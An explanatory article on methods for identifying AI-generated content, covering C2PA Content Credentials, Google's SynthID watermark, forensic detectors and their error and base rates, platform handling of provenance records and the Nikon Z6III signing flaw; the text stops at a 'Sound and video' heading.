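# Telling AI-generated content from human-made content: provenance metadata, watermarks and detectors

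## What it means to tell machine-made content from human-made content

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video and program code that people often cannot tell from human work by reading, looking or listening. Several technical methods are meant to establish the origin. Teachers use them on essays, newsrooms on pictures from strangers, and online platforms on uploads. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that in August 2026 about 24% of the web pages open to automated crawlers contained text that a language model had written or revised. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, European Union law has required providers of generative AI to mark what their systems produce.

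### Four questions behind "is this AI?"

The narrowest question is whether one company's system produced an item. The company is well placed to answer it because it can mark its own output and later look for that mark. The EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, surveyed public checking tools and found that those of Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each recognise only material from the company's own tools. A picture that Meta's checker does not recognise could therefore still have come from TikTok's software, or from a program whose maker does not mark its output.

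Whether any AI made the item is a broader question, and answering it requires a method that works without marks. The same survey describes a method from the chip company Nvidia that looks for statistical traces in video from any source. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthID-Image*, a paper from Google DeepMind, that even a reliable detector of AI content would typically leave the exact origin unknown.

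A picture taken with a real camera can also be altered afterwards. For example, someone might remove a person from the background with software that may or may not use AI.

Knowing where content came from or how it was made does not show whether it is true. A genuine photograph of an old flood can circulate as news of a current one, and a diagram from an image generator can be accurate. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a valid record of origin does not prove the content true, and that how far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the record's signer. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the voluntary rulebook that accompanies the European law, likewise treats a visible AI label as information about whether content is artificial, not whether it is trustworthy.

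### Four technical approaches

Signed metadata is a record of origin that travels in the file beside the content. The main open standard for it is Content Credentials (C2PA). The record is protected by a hash and a digital signature. A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed formula computes from a file, and changing even one pixel changes the string. A digital signature ties that hash to a signer. The signer's software combines the hash with a secret key, a long number that nobody else holds, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key. If the picture or its record has changed since the signing, the check fails. Ordinary photo metadata, such as the camera settings in a JPEG, lacks this protection, and anyone can rewrite it. Signed metadata works only if whoever makes the file cooperates. Its weak point is that the record can be separated from the content. Text in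 a chat window or on a web page has no file to hold such a record.

A watermark is embedded in the content itself. In a picture, an encoder shifts the pixel values by amounts too small to see, and a matching decoder looks for the pattern. Google's SynthID works this way. A text watermark has to work through the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. In a common type of design, a secret key influences the choice so that certain tokens appear slightly more often than they would by chance. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can count the extra occurrences.

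How far a watermark can steer the choice of tokens depends on entropy, which measures how open that choice is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p, in bits. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and the watermark can barely steer the choice. A recited famous poem therefore carries a much weaker signal than an invented story of the same length. Short passages are also hard to watermark, and the Code of Practice exempts text under 200 tokens. Like signed metadata, watermarking needs the maker's cooperation and usually a secret key. With a watermark, though, the checker commonly needs the key too, or access to a service that holds it.

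Forensic detection needs neither cooperation nor a key. The detector looks for traces that tend to separate AI output from human work, and its builders need examples of both. One such trace in text is low perplexity, which means that a language model assigns the sequence of words a high probability. But the trace can have other causes. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, notes that people writing in a second language, or in a technical field with standard phrases, also produce predictable prose. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, argues more generally that origin is a property of the process that produced a text, while a detector can analyze only the result. He had the same models write Russian texts on the same tasks, changing only how the task was worded, and scored the output with four measures of machine-likeness. All four scores moved, three in one direction and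 one in the other, although the origin had not changed. The Code of Practice's drafters judged forensic detection too immature to satisfy the law and left it optional.

In fingerprinting and logging, the maker keeps a record of each output and later compares a questioned item against the collection, without adding anything to the content. A log stores the full text, while a fingerprint is a compact description, usually a "soft" hash. Unlike the hash in a digital signature, a soft hash stays the same or nearly so after small changes. This approach needs the maker's cooperation and a database, but not necessarily a secret key. Nobody can strip a fingerprint from a file, because it is stored separately, but a large enough change to the content will prevent a match. Two different pictures can also share a soft hash, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches. They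 see fingerprints as an aid to manual investigation, not a way to get high-confidence results. Storage costs grow with every output, and a log of everything a system has written for its users raises privacy problems.

### Error rates and base rates

Two numbers describe how well a detector performs. The true positive rate is the share of AI-made (or marked) items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of human-made (or unmarked) items that it flags by mistake. Most detectors compute a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold, so a stricter threshold lowers both rates. A true positive rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Gowal and colleagues, for instance, fixed the false positive rate at 0.1% for every watermark in their comparison, then measured how many marked images went undetected.

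Neither rate answers the question a teacher has, which is how likely it is that a flagged essay really came from AI. That also depends on the base rate, the share of AI-made items among everything checked. Take a detector that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and give it 10,000 essays:

| Base rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
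|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 900 of 990, about 91% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 90 of 189, about 48% |

Both rows use the same detector. In the second row, there are so many human essays that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the AI essays it catches. With base rate b, true positive rate T and false positive rate F, the share of flags that are correct is bT / (bT + (1 − b)F).

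The formula also shows that when AI essays are rare, reducing false positives can improve a detector's accuracy on flagged essays more than catching more AI essays. At a base rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 1%, only about 50% of the detector's flags would be correct even if it caught every AI essay. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1%, with the catch rate still at 90%, would raise that figure to about 90%.

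Real base rates vary between sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the web's best-connected sites contain AI-written or AI-revised text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected. If its error rates stayed the same, the detector in the example would be right in about 92% of its flags on the best-connected sites and about 97% on the least connected.

That proviso matters because a false positive rate depends on both the detector and the material it was measured on. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports rates from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector, for the same set of human-written academic papers from before ChatGPT. The percentage a detector displays is also not necessarily a probability. Schnell observes that "98% AI-generated" could be a rescaled score, a ranking against some reference collection or the share of sentences that look machine-written.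 To be the probability that AI wrote the essay, it would have to include an assumption about the base rate, which the user seldom sees.

### What a missing mark leaves open

Content without a mark may be human-made, or it may be AI-generated content that was never marked or has lost its mark. Anthropic's help page on its Claude models, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists several reasons a mark may be missing. The text may come from a model that did not yet support marking, or be too short for a reliable signal. Someone may have paraphrased or translated it, or mixed it into other writing. A file can lose its metadata when a person re-saves it or takes a screenshot. These gaps occur even when a company marks its output, and many generators do not mark theirs at all.

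Suppose half of 10,000 pictures are AI-made and 40% of those still carry a readable mark. A checker finds 2,000 marks. Of the 8,000 pictures without a mark, 3,000 are AI-made. A missing mark therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 50% to 37.5%, which is far from enough to show that a person made it.

The presence of a mark also needs careful interpretation. People use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise, and Anthropic warns that the output can carry its mark even when someone else supplied the ideas and most of the words.

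### Mixed work

Better detectors would not settle whether text that AI has proofread or translated counts as "AI-written". Schnell describes one writer who drafts an essay alone and asks an AI system to correct the grammar, another who takes an outline from the system and writes every sentence, and a third who supplies the argument, receives a draft and rebuilds each paragraph. Schnell argues that "AI-written" could refer to who supplied the ideas, the structure or the words, and that these may have different sources. Anyone who trains a detector must still choose a rule for sorting the examples into classes. The detector's published accuracy measures agreement with that rule, but a school or publisher may use a different one.

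The choice of which verdicts count as AI use can greatly change a detector's measured error. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence verdicts as AI use, GPTZero's false positive rate per essay rose by an order of magnitude.

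The detectors of early 2025 handled light AI editing particularly poorly. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had language models polish 300 human texts to varying degrees. After minimal polishing by GPT-4o, the share of texts flagged as AI-generated ranged from 10% to 75%, depending on the detector. One detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing, so almost nothing could be inferred from its verdict about how much the AI had done. Translation can instead make machine-made text harder to detect. Kirichenko cites results from CoAT, a large Russian corpus, in which detectors recognised freely generated text with an accuracy of 0.99 but machine-translated text with only 0.62.

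Recent work tries to measure how much AI has edited a text instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate, for each word, whether an AI edit affected it and how substantial the edit was. For a whole text, the scope Q is the share of words affected, the intensity M is the average size of the changes to those words, and their product S = QM is the overall amount of editing. A light polish of every sentence and a complete rewrite of one paragraph can have the same S, though few people would consider them the same kind of help. The estimate rose when an AI edited a text further, fell when people revised AI text, and hardly changed when people edited other people's writing. Such a measure should behave this way, but a school or publisher still has to decide how much editing is too much.

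A retouched photograph raises the same difficulty. If an AI tool removes a lamp post from a holiday picture, nearly all of the image still comes from the camera, so neither "AI-made" nor "untouched" is accurate. A record of what changed, and where, would be more useful. The Code of Practice encourages providers to note the type of operation, and gives object removal as its example. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a blend of real and synthetic material, so these cases will probably become more common.

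When a verdict has consequences for a person, there is more to prove. Schnell separates the steps between a detector's score and a penalty: the text resembles AI output, an AI system produced it, this student used the system, and that use broke the rules. Each step needs its own evidence, and a detector can help with only the first two.

### Editing, conversion and evasion

Marks and detectors have to work on content that may have been edited since it was created. People crop pictures, adjust colours, trim recordings and rewrite sentences for innocent reasons, and even these ordinary edits can defeat a check. The EBU survey cites a Reuters test from July 2026 in which Meta's tool failed to recognise some of the company's own AI images after cropping.

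Format conversion changes the container, often with little visible effect on the content. Examples include saving a picture as another file type, taking a screenshot, and copying text out of a document. Signed metadata is affected most, and Gowal and colleagues note that it is often lost by accident. A text watermark survives copying and pasting because the words stay the same. The Code of Practice groups both format changes and harsher conversions, such as printing and scanning a page, with ordinary processing.

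Deliberate evasion differs from both because someone chooses the change for its effect on the check. Gowal and colleagues define everyday robustness as a watermark's average performance over a range of likely alterations, and security as its performance under the worst alteration an attacker could find. A watermark that survives 99 of 100 common edits does very well on average, but an attacker can defeat it with the one remaining edit. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, so they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as states, to be able to defeat signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints.

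Evasion also takes two forms, removal and forgery. Removal destroys the mark on AI content so that it can pass as human work. Forgery puts a false mark on other content, for example to discredit a genuine photograph by making it appear synthetic. A method can resist one and be weak against the other. Removing signed metadata takes no skill, for example, but forging a valid signature without the secret key is practically impossible if the cryptography is sound.

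## Content Credentials: signed records attached to files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit under the Linux Foundation, publishes Content Credentials, the main standard for signed metadata. The standard was at version 2.4 in July 2026, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). It covers the common image, video and audio formats as well as PDF and Office files. Version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) announced in February, added live video and plain text documents.

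### One picture, from generator to viewer

An image generator that supports Content Credentials attaches a record called a manifest to the pictures it creates. The manifest contains assertions, a claim and a digital signature (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the picture, for example that an AI system created it. The claim ties these statements to the signer, and the signature makes any later change to the manifest detectable.

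The standard defines 20 kinds of assertion, and every manifest must contain two of them. One, the actions assertion, lists what the signer says happened to the picture, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, holds a hash of the picture, which ties the manifest to that exact file. The standard has five types of hard binding because files and devices differ. For instance, some cameras cannot hold a whole file in memory and need a method that processes it in pieces.

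To sign, the generator's maker needs a certificate, a small file in which another organisation, called a certificate authority, vouches that a public key belongs to that maker. Web browsers use the same type of certificate, X.509, to check that a bank's website belongs to the bank. The software can also contact an independent time-stamping service, whose reply shows that the picture and its manifest existed at that moment. The time-stamp keeps the record usable after the certificate expires. A camera without an internet connection can't get a time-stamp, but someone can add one later if the certificate is still valid.

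The designer then opens the picture in an editing program, crops it and pastes in a logo. The old hash no longer matches the file, so the program writes a second manifest, with a new hash and its own signature, and stores it beside the old one. The second manifest lists the uncropped picture as its "parent" and the logo as a "component". Before adding either file, the program checks any manifest attached to it and records the result. If the designer wants to remove an earlier statement, the program deletes it and notes the deletion in the new manifest, as C2PA instructs developers to do.

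If someone edits the picture with software that doesn't support the standard, the chain won't include a record of that edit. A later program can still sign the result, but the viewer then has only the later signer's claim about what came before.

Finally, a news editor receives the picture and opens it in a checking tool, which runs several tests:

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
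|---|---|---|
| The signature fits the manifest | Nobody has changed the record since signing | Whether the record was accurate when signed |
| The hash fits the file | The picture is the same as at signing | Whether the picture shows a real event |
| The certificate leads back to the trust list | A recognised authority issued it | Whether someone misused the key or the device |
| The time-stamp is genuine | Picture and record existed by that time | How much earlier the picture was made |
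| The certificate is not revoked | The authority has not withdrawn it | Misuse that nobody has discovered yet |

Verify, the public checking site that C2PA recommends, has two favourable results. "Valid" means that the record and the picture are intact, and "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's trust list. A record can be valid even if no recognised authority vouches for the signer, so "Trusted" is the result that matters to an editor who doesn't know the source. C2PA itself says that neither result shows whether the content is true.

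### The trust list and the conformance programme

C2PA decides who gets onto the list through a conformance programme, which it launched on 4 June 2025. The programme examines products that write manifests, products that read them, and certificate authorities. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. By comparison, C2PA counted more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates in mid-2026. Products that have not passed can also write manifests, but only their makers vouch that they do it correctly.

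Products that write manifests can reach one of two security levels. The level depends on how well the product protects the content and the statements before signing, the environment in which it runs, and the signing key. The certificate authority reviews the product's design and evidence of its state when the certificate is issued, then records the level in the certificate. In a statement quoted in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), Google announced that its Pixel Camera app had reached Level 2, the higher level. People looking at a picture may never see the level, though. Young and colleagues noted in early 2026 that there was no guidance yet on how the levels should affect what checking tools display.

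Before the programme, the Verify site relied on an interim trust list. Under C2PA's published timetable, that list closed to new entries on 1 January 2026. Certificates already on it work until they expire, and anything signed with them before then will remain valid under the old rules. Checking tools will therefore continue to process records from products that never passed an examination. C2PA encourages toolmakers to distinguish these records from those made by products that did pass, and planned a disclaimer on its own site.

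Young and colleagues list the Google Pixel 10 phone and the Leica M11-P and Canon EOS R1 cameras as models with the standard built in. OpenAI has attached manifests to videos from its Sora app, and Microsoft attaches them to pictures from its Designer program. LinkedIn and YouTube display some of this information to their users. TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). Makers of generators have also had a legal reason to attach such records since the European marking rules took effect in August 2026.

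### The Nikon Z6III: a valid signature on a false record

In August 2025 Nikon added signing to its Z6III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. The photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw, which Nikon confirmed on 4 September, eight days after the release. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack first obtained a valid signature for a picture from a camera that had no certificate. Within weeks he also obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

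The cryptography worked. The hash matched because nobody had changed the file after signing, and the certificate was a real one from Nikon. But the record was already false when it was signed, which a hash cannot detect.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. Revoking a certificate marks it as withdrawn, and a checking tool can then look up its status. But cameras kept their certificates until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service, so an owner who stayed offline could continue to sign pictures. The available checking tools also did not check for revocation unless the user told them to. Horshack's fakes passed unless he forced this check, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted them. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of one open-source tool to make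 the check automatic.

Honest customers were also affected, as Nikon told them that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance. An early time-stamp could not have kept those credentials valid, because the flaw was present in the first release.

Similar failures can happen even at a high security level. In August 2026 Buchanan published an AI-generated image that the Verify site accepted as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app.

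Young and colleagues explain that devices are harder to secure than online services because a camera or computer is in the hands of its owner, who may be the attacker. A company that signs in its own data centre controls the machines and employs the people who run them, whereas on most personal computers the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Phones protect their software better. For cameras, Young and colleagues recommend secure chips that shield the signing process. They conclude that a conventional offline device cannot produce high-confidence records.

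Content Credentials are usually better evidence that an AI company's system generated a picture than that a particular camera took it. The company can sign the record in its own data centre as its model produces the picture, whereas a camera's signature depends on a device that may be in the hands of someone with a motive to deceive.

### Re-saving, screenshots and messaging apps

Copying a file or attaching it to an email normally doesn't change its contents, so the manifest stays intact. If a program that supports the standard saves a picture in another format, it writes a new manifest, so the picture still has a valid one. Other programs tend to drop the old manifest. If they keep it, the hash no longer matches the file and the check fails.

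A screenshot is a new file that never had a manifest. Messaging apps that shrink pictures before sending them also create new files, though Young and colleagues expect support for credentials to grow over time on services including messaging platforms. C2PA advises publishers of AI images to work from the original export and avoid screenshots. In a quick test, a reporter for The Decoder found that a Sora video kept its credentials when he used the app's download button but lost them when he saved it through the browser's menu.

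When the manifest is gone, the checking tool reports only that it found no credentials. C2PA advises people to treat such content cautiously. Most online content currently lacks credentials, and Young and colleagues expect this to remain so until the standard is more widespread. They also warn that if the standard succeeds, people used to signed media may begin to doubt genuine recordings that lack a signature, such as a bystander's footage of a human rights abuse.

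### Recovering a lost manifest

The coalition addresses stripping with the soft binding, which links content to a stored copy of its manifest. The signer puts this copy in an online repository and can also embed an identifier in the pixels as a watermark. A checking tool reads the identifier and looks up the matching manifest in the repository. Alternatively, the tool can compute the picture's fingerprint and search the repository for a similar one.

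C2PA calls a manifest that people can recover in this way a Durable Content Credential. It keeps a public list of watermarking and fingerprinting methods, which anyone can propose additions to, and defines a common way to query repositories. It does not prescribe a watermark or run a central repository. Each repository's operator sets its own privacy policy. Some services need the whole picture for a lookup, while others need only the identifier, which would matter to a journalist with a confidential photograph. Watermarks can also work without a manifest. Google's SynthID, for example, uses one to mark a picture as AI-made.

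Young and colleagues examined how much certainty such combinations provide. They assumed favourable conditions: a company creates and signs the content online, adds a watermark, stores a fingerprint and links all three in its databases. Then they listed what a checking tool could encounter after various attacks and errors. The manifest may be intact, mismatched or missing. The watermark and the fingerprint can each be in five states, for example readable but linked to a manifest with a different hash. The report finds 60 possible combinations, which fall into these groups:

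| What the checking tool finds | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A manifest in the file, with a matching hash | 16 | High |
| No matching manifest in the file, but a watermark leads to a stored one whose hash matches | 4 | High |
| Anything else | 40 | Low or none |

These counts cover possible outcomes and don't measure how often each occurs. They show how much depends on the manifest. An intact manifest is enough, whatever has happened to the other two marks. A watermark can replace a missing manifest only if the stored hash matches the file.

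Requiring a matching hash is strict. If someone has deleted only the metadata, the recovered manifest is as good as the original because the hash still matches. Compression by a website changes the hash, even though the watermark may still lead to the right manifest. The checking tool can then establish that the picture is probably related to a signed one, but not whether the difference is harmless. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic investigators. Under that rule, soft bindings would do little for ordinary viewers of compressed pictures, although compression during distribution is a main reason C2PA gives for having them.

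They are cautious because of what they call reversal attacks, which make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. In one of their examples, someone makes a trivial change to a real photograph with an AI tool, which truthfully records that AI modified the picture. A checker that reads only the watermark might then label the whole photograph as AI-generated or modified, and people who dislike what it shows could dismiss it as fake. A checker with the full manifest could show a thumbnail of the original and mark the edited area, so viewers could see how little had changed.

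The report's opposite example is an AI picture with a false camera record, signed with a stolen certificate. The defence here is a trust list that its maintainers update quickly after a theft; displaying more detail would not help. This kind of upkeep was incomplete in the Nikon case.

### What platforms do with the records

Most people will never upload a picture to a site that checks its Content Credentials. They depend on the platform where they see the picture to keep the record and display it, and in late 2025 most platforms did neither reliably.

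In October 2025, reporters generated a video with Sora and confirmed that it carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI and stating that generative AI had created it. They then posted it on eight social platforms with the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, calling the clip "altered or synthetic content" in a description they had to click to open, without mentioning AI. The test used a single clip, so it does not show how often platforms label AI videos in general.

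The online publication Indicator ran a larger audit before the new laws of summer 2026 took effect. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label output from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

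The Washington Post looked for both the record and a label, while Indicator counted only labels, which a platform can apply without reading any metadata. TikTok, for example, doesn't need a manifest to know that a video came from its own tool. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind the standard, told Indicator that many platforms use the data internally without displaying it. He expected more to display it within months.

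A comparison from February 2026 shows some progress on one platform. Young and colleagues shared a signed image from Microsoft Designer on five services and reproduced what users saw. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, displayed the Content Credentials icon automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the person posting chose to add one. This option is useful for honest users, but someone who wants to deceive people will leave it off. A single image is too little evidence to judge how consistently any of the five services handles such records.

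Membership of the coalition has not reliably predicted whether a platform keeps credentials. Google, Meta and Microsoft were all on its steering committee when their services removed the credentials from the Post's video. Andrew Jenks, the coalition's executive chair, responded that users must have access to information about how content was made and that the industry had to keep developing its approach.

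California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to detect provenance data that follows a recognised standard from January 2027, according to Young and colleagues. Platforms must also show users any information the data contains about whether the content came from AI or a camera, and preserve the data where technically feasible. Young and colleagues warn that "recognised standard" could include ordinary unsigned photo metadata. Platforms might then display false dates or sources that appear officially approved.

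### Trust in signers and the privacy of photographers

Soft bindings are meant to address the complaint that records are easy to strip. Critics also object that the system depends on the honesty and security of everyone who signs. Apple (2026) made this argument on 15 September when it presented Reference Image, an optional camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple says that C2PA-based systems attach the record after capture and then certify each edit, so a failure anywhere in the editing chain can corrupt the result without the viewer being able to tell.

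C2PA replies that certificates of this type have secured websites and signed documents for decades, and that its trust list and conformance programme limit who can sign. It also says the standard complements fact-checking and forensic detection rather than replacing them. The comparison with websites is only partly convincing, because a website's certificate has to establish who is at the other end of a connection, while a camera's record also has to establish that the device signed only what its sensor captured, which the Nikon system failed to do. By September 2025 C2PA had not commissioned an independent review of its specifications, though it could cite two published reviews, one from the US standards institute NIST and one from the National Security Agency with partner agencies.

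Apple's alternative requires viewers to trust Apple instead of a series of editing programs. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes how the phone signs the pixel data at the sensor, and Apple's cloud servers then develop the picture and sign it in Apple's name. Developers who discussed the design pointed out that someone could still photograph a synthetic scene on a screen, and the signature would be correct about what the sensor recorded. Gregory (2026) welcomed the mode more warmly in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. His human rights organisation, WITNESS, has argued for more than a decade that cameras should have such a feature, so that people who film real abuses can answer accusations that they faked the footage.

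The same people may be in danger if a record identifies them. Apple objects that C2PA-based records can tie a picture to a particular device or person. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from a WITNESS report on the standard's privacy risks. A documentary filmmaker films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it anonymously to investigative reporters. Her distributors require software that attaches Content Credentials, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. The footage could expose her as the source even though she used no AI.

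C2PA's design offers some privacy protection because adoption is voluntary and editing programs can remove individual statements from a record. But removing a name from those statements does not hide the signer, because the certificate identifies whoever signed. Microsoft is working on ways to sign anonymously or under a pseudonym and has released an open-source prototype. Apple's mode is also meant to provide anonymity, but developers objected that this depends on Apple's cloud.

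Privacy and reliable marking also call for different default settings. C2PA's 2026 guidance tells organisations to ask whether a product attaches credentials by default. For an agency that publishes AI-generated pictures, automatic credentials prevent careless omissions. But the filmmaker in the WITNESS scenario would be safer with software that attached them only when she asked.

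## SynthID: a watermark inside images, video and sound

SynthID is a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind for images, video, sound and text. A screenshot strips a picture of its Content Credentials, but the SynthID mark is part of the pixels and normally survives in the copy. However, the mark has room only for a short code, which carries much less information than a signed manifest. OpenAI now uses both Content Credentials and SynthID on its images because of these complementary strengths, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). SynthID's text watermark works differently, through the choice of words.

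### Two networks that learn together

In the image version, the encoder that adds the pattern and the decoder that looks for it are both neural networks. The decoder gives each picture a score, which is high if the picture seems to contain the pattern. Gowal and colleagues trained the two networks together, so the encoder learned to make changes the decoder could find, without anyone designing the pattern by hand. In each training step, the encoder marks a picture, and the software applies a random edit, such as a crop or heavier compression, before the decoder receives it. The decoder also receives edited pictures without a mark, so it learns not to flag everything.

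In symbols, let x be a picture, f(x) its marked version, τ a random edit and g the decoder's answer, where +1 means "marked" and −1 means "unmarked". Training searches for the f and g that minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

where ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. A separate condition, d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε, limits how different the marked picture may look from the original. Without τ, the networks could settle on a pattern that vanishes as soon as someone saves the picture as a JPEG.

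Because the formula averages over random edits, it improves robustness to everyday edits more than security against attackers. Gowal and colleagues describe training against the worst possible edit as largely unsolved. They considered resisting attackers with limited computing power and limited information about the networks to be sufficient.

The service turns a score into a verdict by comparing it with the scores of a reference set of unmarked pictures. If k of the n reference pictures score at least as high as the picture being checked, the result is (k + 1) / (n + 1). For example, if 4 of 9,999 reference pictures score that high, the result is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. Flagging only pictures with a result of 0.1% or less keeps the false positive rate at or below 0.1%, provided that the reference set resembles the pictures people check. The service also compares the score with those of marked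 pictures, which lets it withhold a verdict in unclear cases.

Such low rates are necessary at Google's scale. Among a billion unmarked pictures, a false positive rate of 1% would produce ten million false alarms, and even 0.1% would produce a million.

### Quality, robustness and payload

The short code inside the mark is called its payload. In SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, the payload is 136 bits long and fits into a 512-by-512-pixel picture. It can show which model or customer the picture came from. A bolder pattern can hold more bits and survive harsher edits, but people are more likely to see it. Improving image quality, robustness or payload size therefore tends to worsen the other two.

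A watermark is harder to hide in images with little detail, such as logos in flat colours, slow gradients, pixel art and black-and-white images. Google can leave the most difficult ones, such as nearly uniform images, unmarked. This avoids visible flaws but is another reason why an AI-made picture may lack a mark. Very small AI edits may also be too slight for SynthID to mark and detect. Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) gives the example of using AI to recolour a small flower in the background of a photograph.

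Reading the payload is harder than detecting the mark because every bit has to be right. Gowal and colleagues found that the decoder read 99.59% of SynthID-O's bits correctly after edits of random strength, and 98.07% after the strongest edits they tested. If each bit failed independently, all 136 bits would be right in about 57% of pictures after the random edits and 7% after the strongest. Real errors probably cluster in a few badly damaged pictures, so the true shares should be higher. Storing the code with some redundancy also helps. SynthID keeps detection separate from the payload, so a file can register as marked even when its code is too damaged to read, as PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* (2026) points out.

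### Marking after generation or during it

SynthID marks a picture after the generator has finished it, while other schemes add the mark during generation. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture, and a watermarking scheme can hide a pattern in that starting noise. To check a picture later, the detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise.

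Some schemes of this type cause no loss of quality, in the sense that their output follows the same statistical distribution as unmarked output. SynthID always alters a finished picture, so some loss is unavoidable even if nobody can see it. Gowal and colleagues chose this design mainly for practical reasons. Google has many generators and keeps replacing them. One encoder can mark the output of all of them and one decoder can check it, whereas a scheme tied to one generator may need its own detector. Some schemes also check a picture by running the generator backwards, which can take a lot of computation, and Google expects to check pictures orders of magnitude more often than it creates them. Some schemes that work during generation also make a model's pictures less varied, and this loss of variety is very difficult to test for.

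Google can retrain the decoder at any time, for example to counter a new attack. The encoder is harder to replace because pictures that Google marked years ago are still in circulation, and its detectors must continue to recognise the old pattern even if it has a weakness.

### The evaluation of October 2025

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O with seven versions of five rival systems that also mark finished pictures. The rivals included Adobe's TrustMark, Microsoft's InvisMark, and Meta's VideoSeal and WAM. They tested robustness on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, using 30 kinds of edit, including rotations, crops, flips, added noise, compression, colour filters and overlaid text. They applied each edit once at a random strength and once at the most severe strength in its range. The false positive rate was 0.1% for every detector, averaged over the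 severe edits.

The table shows the share of marked pictures that each detector found after severe edits, for SynthID-O and three of its rivals:

| Type of edit | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 100.0% | 84.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| Compression and other quality loss | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
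| Cropping, rotation and other spatial changes | 100.0% | 76.0% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Several edits combined | 98.1% | 56.0% | 31.2% | 27.5% |
| All 30 edits | 99.7% | 83.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |

Compression hardly affected any of these four watermarks. The differences came from spatial changes and from combined edits, where SynthID-O missed about 2% of marked pictures and the next best missed 44%. The results for combined edits are probably the best guide to how well the mark survives a screenshot, which typically resizes a picture and may also crop and recompress it.

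For the quality test, Google generated 1,000 pictures in 25 categories, including difficult ones such as sketches and nearly uniform images. For each watermark, the researchers collected 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones. The raters looked for flaws in one picture at a time, without knowing whether it had a mark. The researchers also included ten pictures with obvious flaws and discarded the ratings of anyone who recognised fewer than 70% of them. SynthID-O added the fewest new flaws, followed by VideoSeal 1.0. StegaStamp withstood noise and compression well but added the most flaws. Standard automatic measures of picture quality matched the human ratings poorly, partly because they missed small but obvious flaws.

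During development, Google's own team used a stricter test. Members saw the original and the marked version side by side and had to pick the marked one. The team aimed for them to be right about half the time, the rate expected from guessing.

These are strong results, but the developers tested their own system on a list of edits that they had drawn up and tuned, and they ran rival systems with default settings. SynthID-O also differs from the version in Google's products, and the comparison included no schemes that add a watermark during generation. Above all, the 30 edits represent everyday use, so the 99.7% figure does not predict how well the mark survives deliberate attempts to destroy it.

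### Sound and video

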